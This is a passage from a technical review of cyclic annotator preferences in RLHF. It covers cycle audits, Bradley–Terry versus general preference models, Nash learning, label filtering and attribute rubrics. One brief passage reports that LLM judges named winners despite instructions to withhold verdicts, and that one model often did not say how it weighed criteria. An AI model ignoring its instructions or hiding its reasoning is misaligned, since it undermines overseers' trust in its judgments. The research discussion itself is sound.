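- **Ties:** The annotator always picks a response, then says whether the two were about equal. The team counts cycles from the picks and analyzes the ties separately, since inconsistent ties are not cycles.
- **No ranking in between:** Butler and Pogrebna asked participants to rank each triple of gambles between the two rounds. Birnbaum notes that this forces a transitive order and may have affected the second round.

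Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, errs on 20 percent of choices, and compares every pair in each of two rounds. The chance of picking A over B, B over C, and C over A in one round is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 percent. The chance of producing that cycle in both rounds is 1.6 percent, and the chance of producing the opposite cycle in both is 0.1 percent. If an annotator with the same error rate truly has the first cycle, the chance of producing it in both rounds is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent, because all six choices must be free of error.

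| | Has the ranking A, B, C | Has a true cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Either cycle in one round | 16% | 52% |
| The same cycle in both rounds | 1.7% | 26% |

A repeated cycle is strong evidence that an annotator's preferences are cyclic. But a truly cyclic annotator fails to repeat the cycle about three times out of four, so counting only repeated cycles greatly undercounts real ones. In three of Butler and Pogrebna's triples, 26, 12 and 17 of the 100 participants repeated the same cycle. After allowing for errors, Birnbaum estimated that 51, 34 and 38 percent truly had that cyclic preference.

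If 1,000 triples contained only noise at this error rate, about 17 would show the same cycle twice. If 5 percent of the triples were truly cyclic, about 30 would, which is a clear difference. If only 1 percent were, about 20 would, which is too close to 17 to tell apart. The audit would take 6,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, that is 500 hours, or 25 hours for each of 20 annotators. The audit would show how common systematic cycles are across the team, but 50 triples per person would rarely identify which annotators have them.

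The team could save some work by skipping comparisons that cannot complete a cycle. Jahan and colleagues class a triple as untestable if B beats both A and C, since no choice between A and C can then create a cycle. Such triples still belong in the total. Without them, an annotator choosing at random would produce cycles in a third of the triples instead of a quarter. Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5 as judges, but these rates are comparable with those in other studies only if the totals include the same kinds of triple. Skipping comparisons also removes some of the repeated choices that the team needs to estimate errors.

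### Reading the results

Suppose the team labels the clearest response in every triple A and the most accurate one C, and finds far more cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A than cycles in the opposite direction. This imbalance alone is not evidence of systematic cycles. A threshold rule would produce it, but so would random error if most annotators rank the responses by clarity. At a 20 percent error rate, annotators who rank the responses A, B, C would produce the first cycle four times as often as its opposite.

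Error rates that differ between pairs can also make cycles repeat. A and C differ most, so they may be the hardest to compare. If an annotator with the ranking A, B, C errs on 10 percent of choices for the neighboring pairs and 40 percent for A and C, the same cycle appears in both rounds 10.5 percent of the time rather than 1.7 percent. The team can detect this problem from the repeated choices, because the annotator reverses 48 percent of verdicts on A and C. The team should therefore estimate a separate error rate for each kind of pair, as the true-and-error model does, before deciding how many repeated cycles to expect.

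Changing standards are harder to deal with. The annotator from earlier judges by accuracy, completeness or clarity, each a third of the time. If the standard can change between comparisons, this annotator produces the same cycle in both rounds 8.9 percent of the time without ever making a mistake. Having the annotator finish all three pairs of a triple in one session makes this less likely, but also makes the responses easier to remember.

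A change of criterion between the two rounds has the opposite effect. An annotator who judges by clarity in the first round and accuracy in the second may reverse every verdict without producing any cycles. The model would treat those reversals as errors and overestimate the error rate. The team would then expect more accidental cycles than really occur, and could dismiss real ones as noise.

Triples in which the annotator reverses all three verdicts help detect such changes. If errors are independent and occur on 20 percent of choices, only about 3 percent of triples should reverse completely. In the Butler and Pogrebna triple where cycles were most common, 8 of the 100 participants switched from the usual cycle to its exact opposite. Error alone would cause this only if a person made exactly one mistake on each pair across the two rounds, which should happen to about 0.2 people in 100 at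 the error rates Birnbaum estimated. His model also fit that triple badly, so some participants' preferences probably changed between rounds, and the 51 percent estimate is less certain than its margin of error suggests. Birnbaum cites simulations in which the model was robust to such changes, but a team that finds many complete reversals should not rely on those simulations.

### What Bradley–Terry training does with a cycle

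Suppose the audit finds an annotator who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80 percent of the time. If the training data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same score. It then predicts a 50 percent chance for either response in each pair, although the annotator has a strong preference in every pair.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) explains why by proving that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses it was compared with, even when they get individual pairs wrong. Here each response wins 80 percent of its comparisons with one rival and 20 percent with the other, for an average of 50 percent.

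The scores change if some comparisons are rarer than others. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of A and B, 100 of B and C, but only 10 of A and C. The best fit now ranks the responses A, B, C, with a gap of about 1.0 between neighbors. It predicts that the annotator picks A over C 88 percent of the time, but they actually do so only 20 percent of the time. The ten comparisons of A and C are too few to correct this error. The annotator's preferences don't favor A overall. A ranks first because it was rarely compared with C, and a different response would rank first if another pair were the rare one.

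| Pair compared only 10 times | Bradley–Terry ranking |
|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

Imbalances like this can arise by accident. If a language model writes responses like B ten times as often as responses like A or C, random pairs will match B with A, and B with C, each ten times as often as A with C. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit the preferences exactly, whether or not they contain a cycle, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each response is sampled.

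If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, repeated training could go around in a circle. When B is common, A gets the highest score, so training makes A more common. If the developers then collect new labels and fit a new reward model to them, C gets the highest score. Once training has made C common, the next reward model gives B the highest score. Scores would rise in each round of training, but the language model would end up where it started.

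### Filtering and correcting labels

One response is to treat labels that don't fit a ranking as mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People first verified a small set of labels, following a detailed protocol. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the result, looked for the kinds of pair it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times.

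They then used reward models to check the remaining data. If the best reward model agreed with a label, they kept the pair. If not, language models judged the pair again. As a further check, they used another reward model trained only on human-verified labels. This left 26 million pairs. In an experimental version, they also used pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, swapping the preferred and rejected responses.

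The results suggest that many of the discarded labels were wrong. The researchers' largest reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Adding the swapped pairs raised the average to 88.6. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model.

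Human checking helped most when annotators had better information. In a separate experiment, the starting model averaged 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. The average rose to 72.1 when annotators were given a description of the task and guidance for that pair, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and other tools. Better information should also reduce cycles that arise because annotators notice different errors in different comparisons, although Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not measure this.

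Filtering does not distinguish a mistake from a preference that the reward model cannot represent. In the example with 100, 100 and 10 comparisons, the annotator makes 42 errors: 20 on A and B, 20 on B and C, and 2 on A and C. A filter based on the fitted scores would correctly flag the first 40, but it would also flag the 8 labels that correctly record the preference for C over A, and keep the 2 that are wrong. If the team then reversed every flagged label, all 210 labels would fit the ranking A, B, C, and the data would no longer show the cycle.

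Filtering is still a good choice if most inconsistencies are mistakes, and the error rates and rarity of cycles in the earlier studies suggest that they usually are. But the audit has to come before filtering, because the filtered data can't show whether annotators have cycles. When a cycle turns up, the team can send the same three pairs back to the same annotator before changing any labels. If the cycle disappears, it was probably noise or a change of standards. If it keeps coming back, the team can leave the triple out of training instead of forcing it into a ranking.

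### Models that can represent a cycle

The alternative is to keep the labels and use a more flexible model. The simplest takes both responses as input and predicts which one the annotator will prefer. It can represent any cycle, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 predictions, while a Bradley–Terry model needs 100 scores.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid most of this cost with what they call a general preference model. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version there are two numbers per response, and the log odds of choosing A over B are

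s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

where a₁ and a₂ belong to A, and b₁ and b₂ to B. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second number is the same for every response. If it is always 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the gap between two scores.

Geometrically, each pair of numbers is an arrow from the center of a circle, and A beats B if the shorter turn from A's arrow to B's is counterclockwise. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, therefore form a cycle. If each arrow has a length of about 1.26, every response beats the next 80 percent of the time, as with the annotator in the example. With enough numbers per response, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences.

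The two-number version has a weakness, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, set out to fix. Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than all three responses in the cycle. To beat them all, D would need to have all three arrows within half a turn counterclockwise. But the arrows in a cycle point in directions all around the circle, so at least one of them is on the wrong side. More numbers per response can solve this for a particular cycle, but for any fixed quantity of numbers there are cycles that leave no room for D. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score, r, to the formula:

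s(A over B) = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic part

The cyclic part is a general preference model. D can now have a high score while A, B and C have equal scores and keep their cycle.

### How much these models improve results

Zhang and colleagues report that the general preference model beat the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. When built on Gemma-2B, a small language model, it averaged 82.29 percent, a lead of 7.44 points. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, its lead was 1.34 points.

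Most of that advantage disappears on RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the model picks the best of four responses. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for the best version of each model.

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Score plus cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The combined model beats the better of its two rivals by small margins of 1.23 and 0.85 points. In one version built on Llama, removing a constraint the researchers added for stability raised the average by 0.58 points.

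The gains also don't show that the models learned cycles from people. RewardBench tests single pairs, where no cycle can appear, and a more flexible formula can improve predictions for other reasons. The part of the combined model labeled "cyclic" is guaranteed to be purely cyclic only if its numbers average zero across responses, and Huang and colleagues found averages of about 0.13 and −0.51 in one trained model. They acknowledge that this part may have captured some of the ordinary ranking, so a developer cannot use its size to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

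Both groups tested their models on cyclic data, but they constructed the cycles themselves. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback that rates each response on several attributes, and changed which attribute decided each pair. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Someone who judged only by honesty would rank the responses C, A, B, so the cycle appears only because the researchers switched to helpfulness to compare B and C.

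On four datasets of this kind, with 216 to 363 examples each, the general preference model was right every time and the Bradley–Terry model was right 50 to 63 percent of the time. No ranking can agree with more than two of the three choices in a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model could have scored at most 67 percent. The test confirms that the new formula can represent cycles, which the mathematics already guarantees.

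Better predictions are useful only if they lead to a better language model. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Llama with each kind of reward model and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained models' answers with its own. The general preference model gave a higher win rate than the Bradley–Terry model in all 12 comparisons, which covered two training methods, two sizes of reward model and three rounds of training. But it also led to longer responses, which judges tend to favor, and after a correction for length it did worse in 10 of the 12. Huang and colleagues report better results for their combined model, including a 46.8 percent win rate on a set of hard prompts, compared with 40.9 percent after Bradley–Terry training. Part of the gain comes from their training schedule, which gives the ordinary scores more weight at first and the cyclic part more weight later.

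### Training without a best response

A model that represents cycles leaves open what the language model should learn to write. If it always writes A, the annotator would prefer C. Munos and colleagues borrow a solution from game theory. They look for a policy, meaning a way of choosing responses, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

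The solution is called a Nash equilibrium. For the 80 percent cycle, it is a policy that writes A, B and C a third of the time each. Against a rival that always writes C, this policy wins 20 percent of the time when it writes A, 80 percent when it writes B, and 50 percent when it writes C, for an average of 50 percent. The average is the same against A or B, so no rival can beat this policy more than half the time.

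In practice, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, and train the model by comparing its responses with those of a blend of its current and original versions. In a text summarization test judged by PaLM 2, their best version beat a model trained with ordinary RLHF 59.8 percent of the time. They caution that the comparison is not fair, because the two methods relied on different learned models, and that they did not intend to show that either is superior. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) develops a more stable way to reach the same kind of equilibrium.

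A random mixture is a reasonable compromise if the annotator's cycle reflects what they value. It makes less sense if the cycle comes from overlooked errors or from ignoring small differences in accuracy. In that case, the annotator might settle on one response after seeing all the facts, and improving the labels would help more than finding a better equilibrium.

### What the claim of intransitive preferences rests on

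Papers on these methods often present intransitive human preferences as an established fact, but most of the works they cite are not about cycles within one person.

Zhang and colleagues cite Tversky, Munos and colleagues, a 1970 magazine column on dice, and a study of why people's choices vary at random. They illustrate "real-world preferences" with a cycle among an apple, a banana and a cherry, but give no data for it. Huang and colleagues cite Tversky, Munos and colleagues, another article on dice, and a book on Condorcet's paradox. In an appendix, they call it a hypothesis that preferences combine a ranking with cycles, and they explain the idea with the board game Stratego. Raheja and Pochhi state flatly that human preferences form cycles, citing only Munos and colleagues.

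| Work cited | Where its cycles or inconsistencies come from |
|---|---|
| Tversky | Individuals, mostly selected because they seemed likely to have cycles |
| Articles on dice | Chance |
| Book on Condorcet's paradox | Groups |
| Study of random choice | Variation in one person's choices |
| Munos and colleagues | Groups and chance, in constructed examples |

The dice show how chance can create a cycle. In a version that Munos and colleagues use, one source produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another produces 1, 6 or 8, and a third produces 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine. The higher number always wins, so the preference between any two numbers is never in doubt. Three language models could beat one another in the same way even if an annotator gave every response a fixed score, which would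 rule out a cycle among the responses themselves.

Munos and colleagues are more careful than the papers that cite them. They say that researchers have long studied intransitivity in individuals, and that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Their model predicts what a randomly chosen person would prefer, so it doesn't require any individual's preferences to be cyclic.

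Tversky is therefore the only source in the table with direct evidence of systematic cycles in individuals, and his participants chose between gambles and college applicants. None of these sources shows that an annotator comparing long responses has cyclic preferences.

### The case for modeling cycles anyway

The best reason to use these models is that training data usually pool labels from many annotators. Majority preferences can be circular even when each annotator is consistent, and a reward model trained on those labels has the same problem as one trained on a single cyclic annotator. One person whose standards change can also produce circular choices. So can a language model if, as Chawla and colleagues propose, it draws on several rankings. A general preference model can fit the pooled choices in all of these cases, but the fit does not show which case produced them.

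Comparing policies directly can also matter when there are no cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three responses fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose a constraint on training leaves only two policies. One always produces the middle response, and the other produces the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best a third of the time. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but people would prefer the middle response to the mixture's slightly more than half the time. Maximizing the average score can therefore lead to a different policy than maximizing the chance of being preferred, and a developer may care more about the second goal.

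The extra flexibility takes little computation, and a model that also includes an ordinary score can rely on that score alone if the data contain no cycles. But the cyclic part may fit noise or a bias toward length instead of real cycles. Since most preference datasets lack complete triples, the model has to infer cycles from patterns across different prompts.

The audit's data would allow a fairer test. A team could fit both kinds of model to the first round of complete triples and see which one better predicts the same annotators' choices in the second round. The team would have a reason to keep the cyclic part only if it improves those predictions, because the Bradley–Terry model is simpler.

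## Rating each attribute separately

Developers can also change the question. Instead of asking for one verdict that weighs accuracy against clarity, they can ask about each attribute on its own. At least three procedures fit that description, and they differ in whether they allow a cycle:

- **Weighted ratings:** The annotator scores each response on each attribute, and the developers add up the scores with fixed weights.
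- **Attribute votes:** The annotator says which of two responses wins on each attribute, and the response with more wins is the overall winner.
- **Ratings, then a choice:** The annotator scores each response on each attribute, then picks the better response overall.

### Which procedures rule out cycles

The table applies them to the accuracy-and-clarity example. A scores 6 for accuracy and 9 for clarity, B scores 7 for both, and C scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity.

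| Procedure | A and B | B and C | A and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ratings, accuracy × 1.5 | A | B | A | Ranking A, B, C |
| Attribute votes of equal weight | Tie | Tie | Tie | No decision |
| Attribute votes, accuracy counting 1.5 and one-point accuracy gaps counting as equal | A | B | C | Cycle |
| Ratings, then a choice | Annotator decides | Annotator decides | Annotator decides | Cycle possible |

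Weighted ratings give each response one total, so the resulting preferences cannot form a cycle. If clarity has a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of w, the totals for A, B and C are 6w + 9, 7w + 7 and 8w + 5. The ranking from best to worst is A, B, C when w is below 2 and C, B, A when it is above 2. At exactly 2, all three responses total 21. As with model judges, cycles can still occur if the annotator scores a response again for each comparison.

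Scores never form a cycle, even if they are random. Developers who switch from comparisons to ratings therefore can't use cycles to detect inconsistency, and need to collect repeated ratings instead.

Attribute votes are less safe because they discard the size of each gap. Accuracy and clarity rank A, B and C in opposite orders, so equal votes cancel out. A third attribute would then decide every pair and produce a ranking. But if three attributes rank the responses in rotating orders, as in the earlier counting example, the majority preference goes in a circle even though the annotator makes no mistakes. The cycle in the table needs only two attributes. A beats B and B beats C on clarity alone, but C beats A by 1.5 to 1. The votes still follow the threshold rule, even though the developers fixed the weights in advance.

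Requiring a larger majority can prevent some cycles. Suppose there are four attributes with no ties, and a response must win on at least three to be preferred. A cycle among three responses would then need nine attribute wins, three for each pair. A consistent ranking on one attribute can contribute at most two of these, so four attributes can contribute at most eight. But a cycle among four responses is still possible if the attributes rank them ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

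*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule: a response wins only if it is better on at least one attribute and worse on none. If the annotator ranks the responses consistently on each attribute, these verdicts cannot form a cycle. But the rule picks no winner when each response is better on a different attribute, so it would decide none of the three pairs in the example.

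Annotators who rate each attribute before choosing can still produce a cycle, because they could record exactly the scores above and then choose by the threshold rule. Rating one attribute at a time might even encourage cycles, since people violated transitivity more often when a display grouped information by attribute. Written scores might instead prompt annotators to add them up, as some of the exam judges did. No study seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

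### Choosing the weights

A list of attributes without weights often doesn't determine a winner. Pan and colleagues give the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The second picks a single option and stays within 12 words. If the first answer's two merits are weighted 0.35 each and the second's 0.15 each, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result.

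Designers can set the weights themselves. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) combined ratings as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on the benchmark RewardBench, so the weights reflect that benchmark's answers rather than a considered view of what users need. Helpfulness and correctness scores were almost interchangeable in their data, so the formula comes close to counting correctness twice.

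A regression can also infer the weights from annotators' overall choices by predicting each choice from the difference between the two responses' ratings on each attribute. The logistic version is a Bradley–Terry model in which each response's score is a weighted sum of its ratings. If an annotator doesn't have fixed weights, the regression cannot recover them. For an annotator who has the cycle in the example and judges each pair equally often, the best fit gives accuracy twice the weight of clarity, which makes all three responses tie.

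Pan and colleagues tried something similar for 80 annotators individually. They took up to eight of each person's earlier choices in which the attributes conflicted, and looked for positive attribute weights that would reproduce those choices. They found such weights for 76 people. The other four may have had cyclic preferences, made mistakes or changed their standards. The test was easy to pass because it used fewer than three choices per person on average. When the researchers used at most four choices per person, the inferred weights predicted a winner in 106 later comparisons where the annotator had also named one, and 16 of those predictions were wrong.

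Weights can also depend on the prompt. Accuracy should presumably count for more in an answer about medication than in a poem. This creates no cycles as long as every response to the same prompt gets the same weights, but cycles can return if the weights change from pair to pair.

When nobody specifies the weights, the judge has to choose them. Pan and colleagues gave six small language models 1,345 pairs in which each response was ahead on at least one of five criteria. The instructions told the models to withhold a verdict on such pairs and banned majority voting. The models still named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of cases. In 577 cases, a model picked the same response in both presentation orders, and it was always the response that won on more criteria. These stable choices therefore matched the counting rule, which can produce cycles.

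Given a clear rule, models that reasoned before answering broke it only twice in 9,720 judgments. But when the instructions did not cover trade-offs, the much stronger GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 44 percent of 400 conflicts, and in two-thirds of those judgments it did not state how it had weighed the criteria.

### When merits should not add up

Adding up ratings assumes that a strength can make up for any weakness. Suppose one medical answer scores 10 for both completeness and clarity but only 2 for accuracy, because it recommends a dangerous dose. Another scores 7 on all three. With equal weights, the dangerous answer wins by 22 to 21. Giving accuracy a weight of 1.5 would fix this case, but it would also change the trade-off between accuracy and clarity when neither answer is dangerous.

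A veto solves the problem more directly. Developers can rank every response that contains a dangerous error below every response that doesn't, then rank each group by total rating. This cannot create a cycle, because each response's position depends only on its own ratings. A formula can also let attributes interact, for example by giving less credit for clarity when a response is inaccurate, since clear writing can make a false claim more persuasive. Cycles become possible only if the rule depends on the gap between two responses' ratings, such as "the safer response wins if it is at least three points safer".

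In the HUMAINE dataset, people judge two models on four criteria and name an overall winner, which gives some idea of how they handle conflicts between criteria. The table, calculated from Pan and colleagues' results, covers comparisons with an overall winner.

| How the four criteria divided | Comparisons | Overall choice went against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three against one, with safety in the majority | 498 | 2.8% |
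| Three against one, with safety alone on the other side | 225 | 6.2% |
| Two against one, with one tied | 2,002 | 13.1% |

Here "safety" means the criterion covering trust, ethics and safety. It seems to have influenced choices somewhat more than the other criteria did, but people rarely let it override the others. Only 14 choices went against the majority in each of the two middle rows, so the difference between those rows is uncertain. The differences in safety may also have been slight in most of these comparisons, and people might react differently to a dangerous answer.

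### Whether annotators keep the attributes apart

Separate ratings add little if annotators form one overall impression and repeat it on every scale. Psychologists call this the halo effect. An annotator who likes a response may rate it as accurate, complete and clear without checking each quality. The weighted total then reflects that overall impression, and the choice of weights hardly matters.

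*HelpSteer* (2023), an early dataset with attribute ratings, had about 200 annotators rate responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, HelpSteer2, used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three for each response. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that newer models almost always write coherently, so correctness now decides how helpful a response is. A halo effect could also produce this correlation, but annotators did not simply give every attribute the same score, since helpfulness correlated at only 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity.

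Annotators also agreed much more on some attributes than others. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Initial agreement | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 |

The team clarified its guidelines along the way, but it kept only the three ratings that agreed best and discarded about half of all annotations. Much of the improvement may therefore come from dropping disagreements. The low figure for coherence is partly due to how little the scores varied, since the average response scored 3.6 out of 4.

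MultiPref collects attribute votes instead of scores. Each annotator says which of two responses is more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, and which is better overall. Two of the four annotators for each pair have a graduate degree in the relevant field. Pan and colleagues examined 3,515 overall choices with a clear winner. In 93 percent of them, the annotator's attribute judgments favored one response without conflict, and the overall choice contradicted those judgments only 23 times.

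Weighing attributes can produce a cycle only if all three pairs involve a trade-off, so this is some evidence that such cycles are rare. If these pairs are typical, no more than 7 percent of triples could contain such a cycle. But MultiPref doesn't ask about clarity, so it misses some trade-offs. Annotators might also decide on a winner and then adjust their attribute judgments to match, a halo effect that could hide conflicts.

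Pan and colleagues then replaced each annotator's attribute judgments with the average of the other three annotators' judgments of the same pair. Among the 2,707 choices that both sets of judgments could decide, the annotator's own attribute judgments contradicted their overall choice in 0.6 percent of cases, while the averaged judgments contradicted it in 28.8 percent. Using a single other annotator gave a similar result, so averaging did not cause the increase. A halo effect would produce this increase, but so would honest disagreement about which response is more truthful or helpful. Disagreement is common in MultiPref, where *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies 39 percent of pairs as having divergent annotator preferences. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the truthfulness judgments with checked facts.

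### Ratings and choices from the same annotators

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses on each of the five HelpSteer attributes and then choose between them. After the researchers averaged several annotators' judgments, the strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time. A five-point scale is too coarse to record many differences that people notice when they compare responses directly.

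Despite this loss of detail, the ratings were as useful for training as the choices. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch on the choices scored 92.7. Training on the ratings first and then on the choices raised the score to 93.7. Using only the ratings, which cannot form a cycle, would have lowered that score by only 0.7 points. A model trained to predict all five attributes scored 92.4, slightly worse than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

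Annotators' stated reasons suggest that several attributes influence their choices. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the later NVIDIA dataset described in the first section, Wang and colleagues searched the written justifications for keywords. About half mentioned correctness, about half coherence, and 31 percent length, although the guidelines treat length only as a tiebreaker. Some annotators may have given length more weight than the guidelines allowed, though mentioning it doesn't prove that it decided their choice.

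### Agreement on form and meaning

Splitting a judgment into separate ratings doesn't always make people agree more. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, with three annotators per pair. On the first day, they gave each pair one overall rating. On the next, they rated similarity of meaning and form separately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.606 for form, 0.373 for the overall rating and 0.329 for meaning.

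With the two questions separated, people agreed well on one attribute, but on the other they agreed slightly less than they had overall. The annotators were judging similarity, not quality, so these figures don't show how well people would agree on which response is clearer or more accurate. The pattern may not carry over to quality ratings, since HelpSteer2's annotators agreed more on correctness than on verbosity.

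Annotators agreed more with themselves than with one another. Each rated three pairs a second time with the responses swapped. They gave the same rating in 19 of 24 cases for meaning, 18 for form and 16 for the overall rating, and never changed a rating by more than one point. The sample is small and the repeats came in the same session, but the annotators seem to have had fairly stable views of meaning that differed from person to person.

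The researchers also tested whether similar formatting makes people think two responses have similar content. They edited three pairs with different content to share headers, bullet points, emphasis and the same kinds of opening and closing. Annotators rated these pairs higher on form, but lower on meaning, than ordinary pairs with different content. With only three pairs, this is weak evidence that people can judge two attributes independently when asked about each separately.

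### Comparing claim by claim

An interface can also divide up what the annotator reads. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break each response into short claims, each with one piece of information. The interface shows the two lists of claims side by side, prints less relevant claims in lighter gray, and links similar claims across the lists with a keyword. Annotators can still read the original responses.

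The researchers recruited 160 people online, and each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. A choice counted as correct if it matched the preference already recorded in a public dataset from Anthropic. Accuracy was 66.3 percent with DxHF and 61.6 percent without it (p = 0.03), and comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. The gain in accuracy was 6.4 points when the researchers left out judgments made with complete confidence. Since choices were scored against earlier human judgments, the study doesn't show that people noticed more factual errors.

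Shi and colleagues did not measure cycles, and could not have done so because they used isolated pairs of responses. The interface might reduce accidental cycles, because annotators are less likely to overlook a claim on one reading and notice it on the next. But it might increase systematic cycles, because linking similar claims draws attention to the points that both responses cover, and those points change when a response is compared with a different one. An annotator who checks only the linked claims could find a different error in each comparison, which produced a cycle in an earlier example. The researchers also caution that DxHF is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style, which depend on the whole text.

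### Different annotators for different attributes

Coyne argues for separating attributes on other grounds. Developers ask annotators to play three roles, often without saying which. Annotators may be asked to apply the developers' own preferences to new cases, to provide evidence about facts or community standards, or to decide a question with the authority of a representative group. Each role calls for different annotators and checks. People with relevant knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct, and agreement among them is a good sign. A representative group should decide whether a model takes a stance on a political controversy, and removing people who disagree would defeat the purpose. A model's tone can follow the developers' preferences.

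A single verdict on which response is better mixes these roles. Coyne therefore recommends a separate process for each attribute, with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining judgments. Coyne doesn't mention cycles, but the proposal would affect them, because no annotator would have to weigh one attribute against another.

Somebody still has to decide how to trade the attributes off against each other. Coyne accepts that how to weigh them is an open question, but argues that every method that trains on a single reward already weighs them implicitly. Developers could then ask whether the weights should come from their own preferences, from evidence or from a representative group. This is a fair reply, but choosing the weights is the hardest part of the judgment, and it remains unsolved. If developers choose them by asking people to compare whole responses again, cycles can return.

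Coyne also acknowledges that separate processes cost more, but cites earlier research in which judging aspects separately gave better results than overall judgments. A further problem is that attribute judgments from different people may not combine into any one person's overall preference, as Pan and colleagues' substitution test showed. This doesn't matter when an expert corrects a layperson about a dose, but it does when the aim is to learn what a particular user would like.

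Separating the annotators also isn't enough to prevent cycles. If each group only names a winner for each pair and the majority decides, the Condorcet paradox can return, so the groups would need to give scores instead.

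## Scoring against a calibrated rubric

Scores prevent cycles, but with a bare scale from 1 to 5, each annotator must decide what earns a 4. One annotator may also be stricter in the afternoon than in the morning. A rubric is a written list of criteria or score levels for marking a response. Calibration means training and checking annotators on shared example responses, so that a score means the same thing across annotators and over time.

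### A short example

Suppose a user asks how to get mold off bathroom tiles. Developers could mark the responses with this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says to open a window or run a fan | 2 |
| Names a suitable cleaner and how to use it | 4 |
| Explains how to keep the mold from returning | 3 |
| Puts the steps in a usable order | 1 |
| Recommends mixing bleach with ammonia | −8 |

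The annotator reads one response at a time, decides whether it meets each criterion, and adds up the points. Response A meets the first three criteria and scores 9. Response B meets all four positive criteria but also recommends the mixture, which releases toxic gas, so it scores 2. Response C names a cleaner, gives usable steps, and scores 5. The ranking is A, C, B, although B is the most complete.

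Other rubrics describe levels of quality. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reproduces one from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Its top level for technical accuracy describes "an ambitious range of sentence structures", and its lowest describes mostly simple sentences. Levels can cover qualities that are hard to reduce to a yes-or-no question, but markers may disagree about what counts as ambitious.

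A rubric could also prevent the cycle described earlier, in which each comparison exposed a different error. Each of the three responses in that cycle got one claim right, got another wrong and left out a third. If the annotator checks all three claims in every response, adding a point for a correct claim and deducting one for a false claim, every response scores zero and the three tie. This works only if the rubric's author anticipated those claims.

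### How calibration works

Calibration usually starts with example responses that have set scores. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, used five children's texts worth 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points. They chose texts that two experts had already rated with close agreement, and each came with notes on its strengths and weaknesses. A rater could then decide, for example, that a new text fell between the second and third examples.

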